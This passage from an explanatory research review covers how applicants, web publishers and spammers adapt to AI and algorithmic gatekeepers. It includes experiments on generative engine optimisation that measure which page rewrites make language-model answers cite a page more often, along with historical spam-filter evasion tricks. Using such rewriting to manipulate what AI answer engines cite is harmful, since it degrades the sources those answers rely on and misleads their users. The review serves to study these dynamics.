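A very high requirement can also remain useful. When θ runs from 1 to 101, a required report of 106 excludes everyone with latent quality below 5 and admits 5% of those with latent quality 10. Qian and Yu use this fact in a "dual-track" rule, in which the employer admits people with strong credentials without asking for a report and lets some of the others qualify by meeting a very high requirement. Under some further conditions, this rule captures nearly all of the small benefit that reports can still provide.

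The rule also means that most applicants don't have to produce reports. Qian and Yu prove that an employer can hire exactly the same people with or without a burdensome requirement, and that in extreme cases the burden of meeting it offsets almost the whole value of the job to applicants. The employer loses nothing by imposing the requirement, so it has no reason of its own to remove it.

The most questionable assumption is that skill at manipulation is unrelated to latent quality. Applications will remain informative if good candidates also get better results from AI, but they could lose their value sooner if AI helps weak candidates most. When the job involves working with AI, skill with the tools is part of what the employer wants.

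### Restoring a useful signal

Relying on credentials shuts out able people who have few of them. Qian and Yu describe a related model by Itai Ashlagi and colleagues, in which AI makes applications less informative and a firm responds by relying more on experience. The firm then rejects inexperienced applicants who would have been good matches, because fully evaluating each of them would cost too much. Those applicants can get a chance again if the firm adds an intermediate assessment that costs more than reading an application but is still relatively cheap.

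Another approach is to deliberately make applying costly. *Can costly signals fix hiring*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes field experiments on large online labour markets in which workers could pay a small amount to signal their interest or availability. In one, paying moved an application to the top of the employer's list. According to the article, the signals improved matching and the matches lasted. Able and less able workers pay the same fee, but it is a better investment for those who expect to get the job. It also favours people who can easily afford it.

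### Writing help that reveals ability

Poor writing can hide a good candidate. A programmer applying in a second language may have the right experience but describe it so badly that an employer gives up reading. In that case, writing help makes the application more informative.

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) contrasts the "signaling view", that good writing is evidence of ability, with the "clarity view", that good writing helps employers judge ability. In a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group algorithmic help with their résumés. That group was more likely to be hired. Résumé quality improved most among people whose writing had been weakest.

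This is strong evidence that writing help can benefit the people who receive it, because the help was offered at random. It is weaker evidence about a market where everyone has help, since some of the gain may have come at the expense of other applicants. The tool also predated the wide use of ChatGPT, and it improved existing résumés rather than writing tailored applications from scratch. Pagan and colleagues cite a later study by Wiles and Horton in which both employers and workers had generative AI. Applications increased, but matching did not become more efficient.

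The Freelancer.com data also suggest that clear writing and tailoring are different signals. Before ChatGPT, a typical increase in the tailoring criteria was worth about as much to an applicant as a $27 price cut, compared with about $7 for the criteria covering skills, experience, English and tone. Help with grammar alone would therefore have left most of the signal on that site intact, but a tool that reads the job post and writes the proposal imitates the tailoring, which employers valued more.

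*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* tests both possibilities with experiments in hiring and start-up investment. When applicants had access to ChatGPT, evaluators' accuracy fell by 4% to 9% overall, but it improved for applicants from countries where English is not the main language. In the paper's model, the difference depends on how much AI improves experts' applications compared with those of non-experts. The two groups become easier to tell apart if experts gain more, perhaps because language had been holding them back, and harder to tell apart if non-experts gain more.

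An employer could find out which effect is stronger among its own applicants by letting a randomly chosen group use AI help and then testing everyone's skills. If applications written with help predicted the test results better, the help would be revealing ability that poor writing had hidden.

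## Web pages that copy what ranks well

Web publishers can search for a query and see which pages outrank theirs, whereas job applicants rarely see the applications that beat theirs. A publisher whose page ranks eighth can read the seven above it, work out what they have in common and rewrite its own page to match. Web search therefore suits the copying route well, because the pages the gatekeeper favours are also the ones others see and imitate.

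Publishers can see how pages rank but not why. If the top pages are long, recent and full of headings, any or none of those features may have helped them. Publishers therefore copy some features that the ranking model depends on and others that the top pages just happen to have.

### How publishers have followed the ranking signals

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing a web page so that it ranks higher for certain queries. Early search engines mostly matched the words in a query with the words on a page, so publishers repeated likely search terms (keyword stuffing). Google's PageRank algorithm used the links between pages, which gave publishers a reason to manipulate links. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) describes both techniques and the later use of neural ranking models, which compare the meaning of a query with the meaning of a page. With these models, publishers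 gain more by writing about what searchers want to know than by repeating their exact words.

Publishers also adjust a page's structure, including its headings, description and web address. These changes can help readers as well as raise the page's rank, so SEO includes both gaming and improvement. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use SEO in some form.

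Many search tools now have a language model write an answer and cite a few web pages as sources. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing a page so that it features more prominently in these answers. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues with defining the practice in 2024, and tests 15 rewriting techniques on questions with five source pages each. Its main visibility score counts the words in sentences that cite a page and gives earlier sentences more weight. If all five pages had an equal share of the answer, each would score about 20.

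| Change to the page | Score when gpt-oss-120b writes the answer | Score when Llama-3.3-70B writes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Adding quotations | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Adding statistics | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| Shortening the text | 23.4 | 21.1 |
| Keyword stuffing | 20.5 | 21.7 |

The best technique depends on which model writes the answer. Of these five techniques, shortening the text worked best with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, but was the least effective rewrite with Meta's Llama.

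### Competitions for first place

Oren Kurland and Moshe Tennenholtz of the Technion have run experiments with colleagues in which students compete to rank highly. Each student receives a query and a starting text, then rewrites the text over several rounds. After each round, the students see everyone's texts in ranked order. In a 2017 competition run by Nimrod Raifer and colleagues, students tended to copy from texts that had ranked highly. The same researchers used game theory to argue that such copying is sensible for publishers who don't know the ranking rule, since past rankings are almost their only evidence about it.

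In *Driving the Herd*, Goren and Tennenholtz (2021) tested whether students would also copy a bad example. They ran 240 five-round competitions with 100 students, who could earn bonus marks for ranking well. In 150 of these, the researchers put a text of their own in first place, whatever score the ranking model gave it.

| Text that the researchers put first | How the students' texts changed |
|---|---|
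| Relevant but very short (30 words on average) | Became much shorter over four rounds, then slightly longer |
| Contained the query's words but did not answer the query | Became much less relevant |
| Relevant but avoided the query's words | Used fewer of the query's words at first, then more in the last round or two |

For the query "barbados", for instance, the text without query words called the island "Bimshire". The students removed the query words even though they were taking a course on information retrieval and knew that search engines look for them. The ranking model rewarded query words, so removing them probably lowered some students' ranks, which would explain why the words came back.

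Another 60 competitions had no planted text but used a ranking rule that favoured one part of the topic, such as the flag of Barbados. The students' wording moved towards that part, and by the main measure it moved further than when students had a planted text to copy. This setup is more like an AI gatekeeper with a preference its operator never intended than the planted-text setup is.

The experiment is strong evidence that people copy winners even when doing so goes against what they know. It is weak evidence about how long a bad example keeps influencing people, because the texts had at most 150 words, the competitions were short, and the planted text could not lose its place in the ranking. The partial recoveries suggest that people stop copying a feature once it fails to help them.

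Publishers usually want to rank for more than one query. In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024) ran competitions over several queries on the same topic and again found that students copied earlier winners. The students copied less when they could use generative AI tools, perhaps because the tools gave them another source of wording.

Language models also copy text that ranks well. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) cites evidence of this from competitions between models and from competitions that include both models and humans, and warns that the copying makes texts less diverse. It also cites findings that ranking models favour text written by language models, much as résumé screeners do.

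A publisher's model can also learn from rankings without anyone working out what top-ranked pages have in common. Mordo and colleagues had a language model write several versions of a text and a ranking model order them, then trained the language model to make the top version more likely and the bottom version less likely. The trained models consistently beat models that had only received instructions, even under ranking models not used in training. A publisher could use this method to adapt to a hidden ranking rule from the order of the results alone.

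### Product reviews in real search results

Bevendorff and colleagues looked for signs of optimisation on real search engines. Between August 2022 and September 2023, they repeatedly collected the top 20 results for 7,392 product-review queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They used Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so the study effectively covers two rankings.

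Many review pages contain affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader clicks or buys. For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses a simple word-matching formula. They also examined ClueWeb22, the collection of popular web pages that ChatNoir searches.

| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Pages classified as reviews |
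|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2% | 7% |

ChatNoir is a fairer comparison than ClueWeb22 as a whole, because most pages in ClueWeb22 have nothing to do with product reviews. But some of the gap between ChatNoir and the commercial engines exists because the commercial engines found more reviews, which the queries were meant to find.

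Within the commercial results, higher-ranked pages had, on average, more affiliate links, longer texts, more headings relative to paragraphs and more repetitive wording. The average number of affiliate links fell almost steadily from first place to twentieth, with a correlation of −0.99 between position and number of links.

That figure is very weak evidence about any single page, because each of the 20 averages covers a huge number of pages, and averaging removes most of the variation between them. The researchers stress that affiliate links can't predict where an individual page will rank. The links also may not have caused the high ranks. Sites that earn good commissions can afford better optimisation, and a high rank makes adding links more profitable.

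The evidence on text quality is also indirect, because it comes from measures such as word variety rather than from readers' ratings. One such measure, the ratio of different words to total words, falls as any text gets longer, and the top pages were longer. The study didn't track how publishers revised their pages, so it can't show how much of the pattern came from copying. Its results apply to product reviews, where publishers have an unusually direct financial interest in rank, and to the search engines of 2022 and 2023.

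The study found mixed changes over time, so it doesn't support a simple yes to the question in its title. Many spam sites vanished soon after Google updated its ranking, but pages with affiliate links gradually regained ground between updates. Google's results still contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start. On Bing, the number of links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Word variety declined on all three engines.

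### Twenty rounds of rewriting in a simulation

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what the search-engine study could not observe, a whole population of pages that publishers repeatedly rewrite to resemble the winners. They took existing pages from six domains: retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debate. Each domain had 20 queries with five to ten pages per query. Every round had up to four steps:

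1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the pages for each query. It did this five times with the pages in different orders, and the researchers averaged the ranks.
2. A simple statistical model compared the top 10% of pages with the rest on 25 features, including length, headings, citations and similarity to the query. It picked the five features that best distinguished the winners, and the winners' average on each became the target.
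3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrote a random selection of the other pages, about 29% on average, to bring them closer to the targets. Its instructions were to keep the facts and invent nothing.
4. In every fifth round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each page from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The ranking model stayed the same for all 20 rounds. Its rankings were a reasonable stand-in for visibility in AI-written answers. When Gemini wrote answers from the same pages, a page it cited outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time.

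The rewritten pages moved towards the targets by design, so that movement is not a finding. To test whether pages that fit the winners' profile would still tend to be good, the researchers measured the rank correlation between a page's closeness to the current profile and its judged quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that closer pages were always judged better, and 0 would mean that closeness and quality were unrelated.

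| Domain | Correlation between fit and quality, start → round 20 | Average quality, start → round 20 | Similarity between pages, start → round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
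| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

The correlation was weak from the start, averaging 0.12, so the winners' profile was never a good guide to quality. Over 20 rounds it fell in all six domains, and the average dropped by 0.068, to less than half its starting value.

The average correlation had already dropped to 0.07 by round 5 and changed little after that. The correlation fluctuated within individual domains. In news, it was 0.191 in round 15, higher than at the start, but ended at 0.060. The average decline is therefore better evidence than the result for any one domain.

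### Was copying the winners to blame?

Repeated rewriting by a language model might weaken the correlation regardless of the target. To test this, Gao and colleagues repeated the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen targets.

| Domain | Correlation when pages copied the winners | Correlation with random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 0.096 → 0.097 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 0.221 → 0.185 |
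| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 0.009 → 0.023 |

The comparison is convincing for retail, where the correlation started at similar levels in both versions and fell only in the one that copied winners. In news, the correlation also fell in the random-target version, by about a third as much. The debate comparison adds little, because the correlation in the random-target version started near zero and had almost no room to fall. Copying the winners probably caused much of the decline, but three domains are too few to say how much.

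Errors in the rewriting are an unlikely explanation. Another model checked 3,472 of the rewritten pages and found invented content in 3.4% of them, and the overall pass rate did not fall over time. The quality scores are less certain. Three people rated 60 of the pages, and their scores correlated at 0.58 with the model's, which is high enough to detect a broad trend but too low to trust small differences.

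### Why a feature can lose its meaning while pages stay as good

In the simulation, pages revised to rank higher barely became more similar. Their average quality was slightly lower at the end in most domains, but the only clear drop was in books, and quality rose in retail.

The correlation can still fall. Suppose ten pages answer a query, five good and five poor. Four of the good pages and one of the poor ones use bulleted lists, so four out of five pages with lists are good. The ranking model favours lists, and three more of the poor pages add them. Eight pages now have lists, and only half of those are good. No page has become worse and each still has its own content, but lists no longer help anyone find the good pages.

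A searcher who relied on a ranking by lists would still be worse off, because the top result would be good half the time instead of four times in five. This is an example of Goodhart's law in which the pages people produce get no worse, so an operator who monitored only their average quality would miss the problem.

It is less clear whether searchers would have been worse off in CHASE. Gao and colleagues measured how well pages fitted a profile of five features, which they refitted each round. Gemini processed the whole text, so its rankings could depend on things the profile left out. The results therefore show that the visible features of successful pages became less informative about quality, but they don't show that Gemini became worse at ranking good pages first.

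Pages could also converge in layout and tone without changing the similarity figures much, because those figures compare the overall meaning of pages that answer the same query. The rewriting model was also instructed to keep the facts. In every domain, however, the 25 features separated the top pages from the rest more easily at the end than at the start. If all the pages had converged on one style, this should have become harder.

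### The cost of leaving a page alone

A publisher that leaves its page unchanged can still lose visibility when its rivals rewrite theirs. Sourirajan and colleagues measured the loss by having a language model rewrite zero to four of a page's four rivals. With gpt-oss-120b writing the answers, an unchanged page scored 20.0 when no rival had been rewritten and 18.0 on average across all five cases, which implies an average of about 17.5 in the four cases with rewriting. The loss was smaller with Llama, from 20.2 with no rewriting to an average of 19.2 across all five cases.

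Rewriting protects a page's visibility less as more rivals rewrite theirs. When all four rivals had rewritten, pages that used a single standard technique were less visible than an unchanged page had been when nobody rewrote. A page gains a larger share of the answer only when other pages lose some, so five equally skilled publishers who all rewrite would end up with equal shares again and gain nothing from the effort.

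The researchers did better by training a small model to read all five competing pages and choose a combination of techniques for one of them. Pages rewritten this way scored 32.6 against unchanged rivals and 29.9 on average across the five cases. But a rating of how faithfully the resulting answers reflected the original sources fell from 8.3 to 4.9. The researchers point out that this rating penalises any departure from the original text, including true additions. Still, publishers who compete this way have little reason to stay close to what they first wrote.

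These simulations use synthetic rivals and skip the step where a real search tool selects the pages the model will read. They are good evidence that the benefits of GEO depend on how many others use it, but losses on commercial services could be much larger or smaller.

### Whether publishers' adaptation settles down

If publishers keep responding to one another, their pages might eventually stop changing. This would be a Nash equilibrium, in which no publisher can gain by changing its page while the others keep theirs. When publishers compete for one query and the engine ranks by relevance alone, an equilibrium exists, but its pages tend to be similar.

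When publishers compete for several queries, their pages can fail to settle into a stable state. Suppose two publishers compete for three queries, and whichever page devotes more space to a query ranks first for it. If one publisher divides its page equally, the other can devote half of its page to each of two queries and win both. The first can then give 60% of its page to one of those queries and 40% to the neglected one, and win those two. Whatever the rival does, a publisher can give up the query to which the rival devotes the most space and win the other two, so the rewriting never ends.

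Nachimovsky and Raiber work out when this happens. In their model, a page's score for a query rises until the query takes up a share p of the page and then falls, as it might if the engine penalises keyword stuffing. With two publishers and m queries, where m is at least three, an equilibrium exists only if

p ≤ 1/(m − 1).

With three queries, p can therefore be at most one half. Even when p is one half, publishers who always make their best move can cycle forever without reaching the equilibrium.

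A search engine might try to prevent copying by rewarding variety. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses two established ways of doing this. xQuAD rewards pages that cover parts of the topic that higher-ranked pages have not covered well, and xMMR rewards pages that differ from those ranked above them.

xQuAD can still lead every publisher to write the same page. Suppose that half of searchers want one thing and half want another, and that a page midway between the two is 75% relevant to each. Once such a page ranks first, the two groups' needs are equally unmet, so the best second page is also midway between them. Reinman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever searchers' interests are symmetrical around an average. When interests are lopsided and there are at least three publishers, there may be no equilibrium.

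xMMR prevents identical pages, because a copy of a higher-ranked page gains its publisher nothing. With two publishers the result is both varied and stable. With three or more, an equilibrium may not exist, and the publishers can go on moving away from one another indefinitely.

As an alternative, Reinman and colleagues propose filling each place in the ranking with the page that would benefit users most there, given the pages above it. The publisher that wins ties can then choose the best page overall, the next can choose the best addition to it, and so on, until nobody has a reason to change. An equilibrium therefore always exists, but whether the pages vary depends on the version used. A version based on xQuAD still produces identical pages when interests are symmetrical, while one based on xMMR guarantees both equilibrium and variety. These results assume that publishers know the ranking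 rule and can write any page at no cost. Real publishers don't meet these assumptions, so they are slower to adapt and harder to predict.

An AI-written answer depends partly on the pages that compete for a place in it, so when a publisher edits its page to be more like the current answer, the answer may change too. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers that want credit as a source but lose something by departing from their original page.

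Whether the publishers settle depends on how the system shares out credit. A winner-takes-all rule gives all of it to the page closest to the answer. Under a linear rule, publisher i's share is

1/n + m × (average distance of the other pages from the answer − distance of page i),

where n is the number of publishers and m, which is at most 1/n, sets how much relevance counts. Suppose that there are five publishers, m is 0.2, one page is at a distance of 0.1 and the others average 0.3. The closest page gets 24% of the credit under the linear rule and 100% under winner-takes-all. A publisher that falls just behind loses a little under the first rule and everything under the second.

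Dekel and colleagues prove that publishers always settle under the linear rule if the system uses every publisher's page to write its answer. Publishers are no longer guaranteed to settle if the system first selects only the pages closest to the question, as many real systems do. In 500 simulations of each setting, with five publishers per simulation, publishers almost never settled under winner-takes-all competition. They settled every time under a softer rule, which gives closer pages more credit without giving any page all of it, when the system used all the pages. But the researchers also proved that in some cases publishers may never settle under this softer rule if it favours closer pages strongly enough.

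A less stable system can be better for users. In most of the simulations that varied how much the answer depended on publishers' pages, winner-takes-all gave users more relevant answers and sources than the other two rules. Publishers fared worse under it because they had to change their pages more drastically to get any credit. An operator that wants pages to stop changing may therefore have to accept less relevant answers.

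## Spam and filters that adapt to each other

Web publishers rewrite their pages to suit a ranking model, and search engines then revise the model. Email offers a longer public record of two sides adapting to each other. Spam filters have learned from examples since the late 1990s, and spammers lose money when a filter blocks them. A public archive has collected spam continuously since 1998, so researchers can test how well a filter from one year classifies mail from another.

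### How a learned filter scores words

Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, three researchers who worked on spam filters, describe the early learned filters in *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (2007), an article in *Communications of the ACM*. The operator gives a learning algorithm examples of spam and good mail, and the algorithm finds the characteristics that distinguish them. One of the simplest methods, Naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurs in the two sets. It then multiplies the odds that a message is spam by a ratio for each word w in the message:

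P(w | spam) / P(w | good).

Suppose that spam and good mail are equally common, and that "free" and "money" each appear in 20% of spam and 2% of good mail. Each word multiplies the odds of spam by 10, so the odds that a message containing both is spam are 100 to 1. Operators usually block only messages that are almost certainly spam. If the threshold is 50 to 1, the filter blocks this one. If the spammer adds "meeting", which appears in 1% of spam and 10% of good mail, the odds fall to 10 to 1 and the message gets through with the same sales pitch.

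The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence. Later algorithms, such as logistic regression, adjust the weights of all the words together. According to Heckerman and colleagues, such algorithms can halve the amount of spam that gets past the filter. They still add up evidence word by word, so a spammer can make a message look less like spam by removing words with high weights and adding innocent ones.

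### An early filter without updates

Microsoft trained its first learned filter on email that 20 users had collected from their own inboxes and labelled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. Spam was fairly static then, and words such as "sex", "free" and "money" remained good indicators for a long time. As filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which to add. The article is evidence that the old filter went out of date, but it gives no accuracy figures to show how fast.

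Microsoft responded by retraining much more often. By 2007, its Hotmail service was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received. It could train a new filter from scratch on over a million messages in about an hour.

Spammers also experimented by opening accounts on the large email services and sending themselves test messages until one got past the filter. Some kept checking those accounts while sending in bulk, and changed technique when their messages stopped arriving.

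In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised words by replacing letters with HTML character codes, which a mail program displays as normal letters. Legitimate mail rarely uses these codes for ordinary letters, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 it had disappeared. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with invisible HTML tags rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers can split words this way using many different tags, some of them hard to detect.

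Heckerman and colleagues also found that some filtering techniques worked well on a broad range of stored mail, but spammers adapted within a week after Hotmail deployed them. Tests on stored mail cannot reveal this problem because the people who wrote that mail were responding to earlier filters.

### Six filters and twelve years of spam

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues made the most detailed long-term comparison in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010). They used SpamAssassin, a free filter that combines several methods, including a large set of rules. Each rule checks for one sign of spam, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", and adds points to the message's score if it finds it. A total of five points normally marks the message as spam.

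The researchers ran six releases of the filter, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They switched off the rules that needed outside information, such as lists of known spam senders, because old copies of that information were not always available. The study therefore tests how well the filters recognised spam by its content and structure, not how much they would have blocked in everyday use.

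SpamAssassin's developers changed many of the rules between releases. The 2003 release dropped 347 of the previous 655 rules and added 283. Guerra and colleagues counted how many of each release's new rules matched the average message over time. The number peaked around the year of release and then fell, except for the 2009 release, which was too recent to judge.

They also identified the best release for each message, meaning the one with the most matching rules. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out.

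However, a release can lose first place and still catch the message. Grouping the messages by which releases detected them shows this.

| Share of all spam in the study | Detected by the four releases from 2002 to 2005 | Detected by 3.2.0 (2007) | Detected by 3.3.0 (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 57–88% | 98% | 97% |
| 36% | 2–22% | 100% | 99% |
| 12% | 1–20% | 0% | 100% |
| 11% | 2–17% | 33% | 0% |

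A clustering algorithm formed the groups from the detection results, which explains some of the sharp contrast between them. The group in the second row still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, three years after SpamAssassin began to detect it reliably. Many spammers evidently did not adapt to this filter, or did not need to.

The messages in the last row mostly date from before 2002. Guerra and colleagues think earlier releases probably caught them, and that the developers later dropped the rules for them because such spam had become rare. An update can therefore make a filter worse at detecting old spam, which gives spammers a reason to bring it back. The share of spam best matched by version 3.2.0 rose again in 2010, and the researchers suggest some spammers had returned to a tactic that the 2009 release detected less well.

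### Extinction and coexistence

In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb borrowed two terms from biology to describe what happens to spam techniques. Extinction means a technique's use falls to zero or near zero during the study period. Coexistence means it remains in use to the end even though filters detect it. Pu and Webb called the remaining patterns complex because they fluctuated or combined different trends.

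*Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, used 169,274 messages received in South Africa between 2003 and 2007 to replicate an earlier study. Both studies ran SpamAssassin's tests on each month's spam and classified how often each test matched over time.

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 48% | 51% |
| Coexistence | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

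The agreement on extinction is weaker than it looks. Pu and Webb did not publish how they classified techniques, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own method, which also counts a technique as extinct if it was consistently absent. The two studies used different versions of SpamAssassin with different tests.

Guerra and colleagues found clear examples of both patterns by comparing how common each technique was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it.

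| Technique | First release to detect it | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer identifies itself by four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Spammers may keep using a technique that a filter detects because matching a single rule seldom adds enough points to block a message, or because the technique is hard to give up. A spammer can easily stop writing subject lines in capitals, but the way a computer identifies itself may depend on the machines and software the spammer has. A filter will probably stay accurate longer if it relies on features that are hard for spammers to change.

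### Did the filters cause the changes?

Guerra and colleagues interpret the decline after each release as a reaction by spammers, but the same pattern could appear even if no spammer knew that SpamAssassin existed. Developers write rules for techniques that are common at the time, and many of those techniques would have declined anyway as campaigns ended and products changed. A rule also has an unfair advantage when tested on the spam that inspired it. Zdziarski (2004), in *Response to Gordon Cormack's Study of Spam Detection*, raised this objection to another test of SpamAssassin, which used eight months of mail. He argued that a fair test would have used rules written before any of that mail arrived.

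A change in the archive's spam traps may also have caused the steep drop for version 3.2.0. The archive collects mail through these traps, addresses that no real person uses. Wang, Irani and Pu report in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013) that one trap accepted mail for a whole range of addresses and caused a huge spike in 2006. The archive's owner disabled that trap after 2006 because most of its mail duplicated other spam.

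Removing this trap could have greatly changed the result. In an invented example, if the trap supplied half of the 2006 messages, and version 3.2.0 was the best match for 90% of those and 40% of the rest, the overall figure for 2006 would be 65%. Without the trap, it would fall to 40% even if no spammer changed anything. The drop between 2006 and 2007 is therefore poor evidence of how quickly spammers reacted.

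Spam that hid words with HTML tricks began a slow decline at the end of 2003, which Pu and Webb attributed to better filters. Guerra and colleagues cite SpamAssassin's rules against these tricks as support for this explanation, but those rules appeared in 2004, too late to have started the decline. Other filters might have started it.

Hotmail's experience is better evidence that spammers reacted deliberately to filters, because its engineers knew when they deployed each change and saw spammers respond within days. Hotmail was also a much more valuable target than SpamAssassin. SpamAssassin publishes its rules, but spammers may have had little reason to study them if most of their potential victims used large commercial services.

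### How fast spam changes

Terry Sullivan argued in 2004 that rapid change in spam was a myth. He applied SpamAssassin's rules to several years of one person's spam and used a statistical method to condense the results into two dimensions. One dimension, which kept 70% of the information, was stable over time, while the other, which kept 16%, changed. Thomas Juntunen, who supplied the mail, wrote to the developers of another filter that the collection held about 12,000 messages, but Guerra and colleagues give the size of Sullivan's dataset as 2,500.

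"Slowly" here still means within months. Zdziarski cites Sullivan's research as evidence of this pace, and adds that other tests show a major change every four to six months on average. Sharma, Myers and Lewis, of the security company Proofpoint, write in *Continual feature selection* that an important feature can become irrelevant after a few months. Sullivan's conclusion is therefore an argument against the idea that spam changes completely from week to week, but not against regular updates.

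His method also tends to understate change, because a fixed set of rules can detect only the techniques its developers already knew. If spammers replace a known trick with an unknown one, the method records the decline of the known trick but misses its replacement. Pu and Webb's study has the same limitation because it used a single release of the filter.

A single spam-filter rule can keep working for months after it becomes public. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005), a post by the SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason, follows a rule that detected an unusual marker separating the parts of an email. The rule matched 17% of the project's spam and no good mail. Its effectiveness stayed about level for the four months between its publication and its first release, then declined very slowly. Eight months after release, it still caught a good portion of spam. Mason chose this rule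 to show that very successful rules can last, so it is not a typical case. He suspected that the rule lasted because many spammers used pirated software and could not get updates, and because AOL's customers were a more attractive target than SpamAssassin's users.

A few well-equipped spammers may respond to every filter update, while others use the same software until they give up. The total mix of spam can therefore change slowly even while some spammers adapt within days. If the others quit, the mix changes without any of them learning anything, as in the replicator equation.

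### Tests of learned filters on mail from other years

SpamAssassin's developers wrote most of the rules in these studies by hand, so the results may not apply to filters that learn their own features. In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Bhuthegowda (2018) trained a separate logistic regression filter on each year of the archive from 2000 to 2016 and tested it on the other years. The filter trained on spam from 2000 lost accuracy quickly after 2001, but those trained on 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed highly accurate in every year.

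That result is less reassuring than it seems because every filter used the same good mail, which came from employees of the energy company Enron around 2000 and 2001. A filter could do well in any year by learning to recognise Enron's mail. Some did this to an extent, since the names "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of good mail in a model trained on all years. The filter trained on 2000 also had far fewer examples than the later ones, which could explain its poor performance.

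Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *A review of spam email detection*, avoided the problem of shared good mail by using five collections, each with its own good mail and spam. They trained four filters on each collection. Accuracy was always above 95% on held-out mail from the same collection, but usually much lower on mail from the others.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
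|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, 2002–2006 | Same collection | 99% |
| SpamAssassin, 2002–2006 | Enron-Spam, 2006 | 63% |
| SpamAssassin, 2002–2006 | CSDMC, 2010 | 92% |
| CSDMC, 2010 | SpamAssassin, 2002–2006 | 99% |
| CSDMC, 2010 | Ling-Spam, 2000 | 55% |

All five results are for the same type of filter, a support vector machine. The filter trained on mail from 2002 to 2006 did much better on the 2010 collection than on the one from 2006. The SpamAssassin and CSDMC collections both contain mail from public forums, while Enron-Spam contains employees' mail. The source of the mail therefore seems to matter more than its age in these tests, and the drop in accuracy does not measure how fast spammers adapt.

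The researchers also tested the filters on English-language spam from 2010 and 2018. A filter trained in 2007 caught 86% of the 2010 spam and 97% of the 2018 spam, probably because it flagged so much mail of every kind. It wrongly flagged between 27% and 74% of the good mail in the other collections. Another filter, trained in 2010, caught 88% of the spam from that year and 76% from 2018.

Competitive tests that Cormack organised produced a similar puzzle. Old and new filters performed about equally well on old and new email, yet filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old. One explanation is that spammers rotate among techniques, so spam keeps changing without getting harder to detect. If so, a filter needs recent examples but not a better algorithm. Heckerman and colleagues left open whether this explanation was right.

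Google reports a high block rate for Gmail, but a filter can keep such a rate either because spammers have stopped adapting or because its operator retrains it as fast as they adapt. To find out which, the operator would have to keep an old copy of the filter and run it on new mail without letting it block anything.

Language models probably make it easier for spammers to adapt. Many filters compare incoming mail with known spam, and spammers used to defeat them by inserting random text or altering images. A language model can instead write a different, fluent version of each message. The newest spam in the tests above dates from 2018, before such models were widely available, so the results may understate how quickly spammers can now change their wording.

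### When repeated retraining settles

If an operator keeps retraining a filter and spammers keep responding, the two might eventually stop changing. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues work out when this must happen. They call a prediction performative if it changes the data it is meant to predict. After each retraining, the population responds to the new model, and the operator fits the next model to the resulting data. The process is certain to settle if

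ε < γ/β.

The symbols measure three properties of the population and the training method:

- ε is the population's sensitivity. If the model's parameters change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε units.
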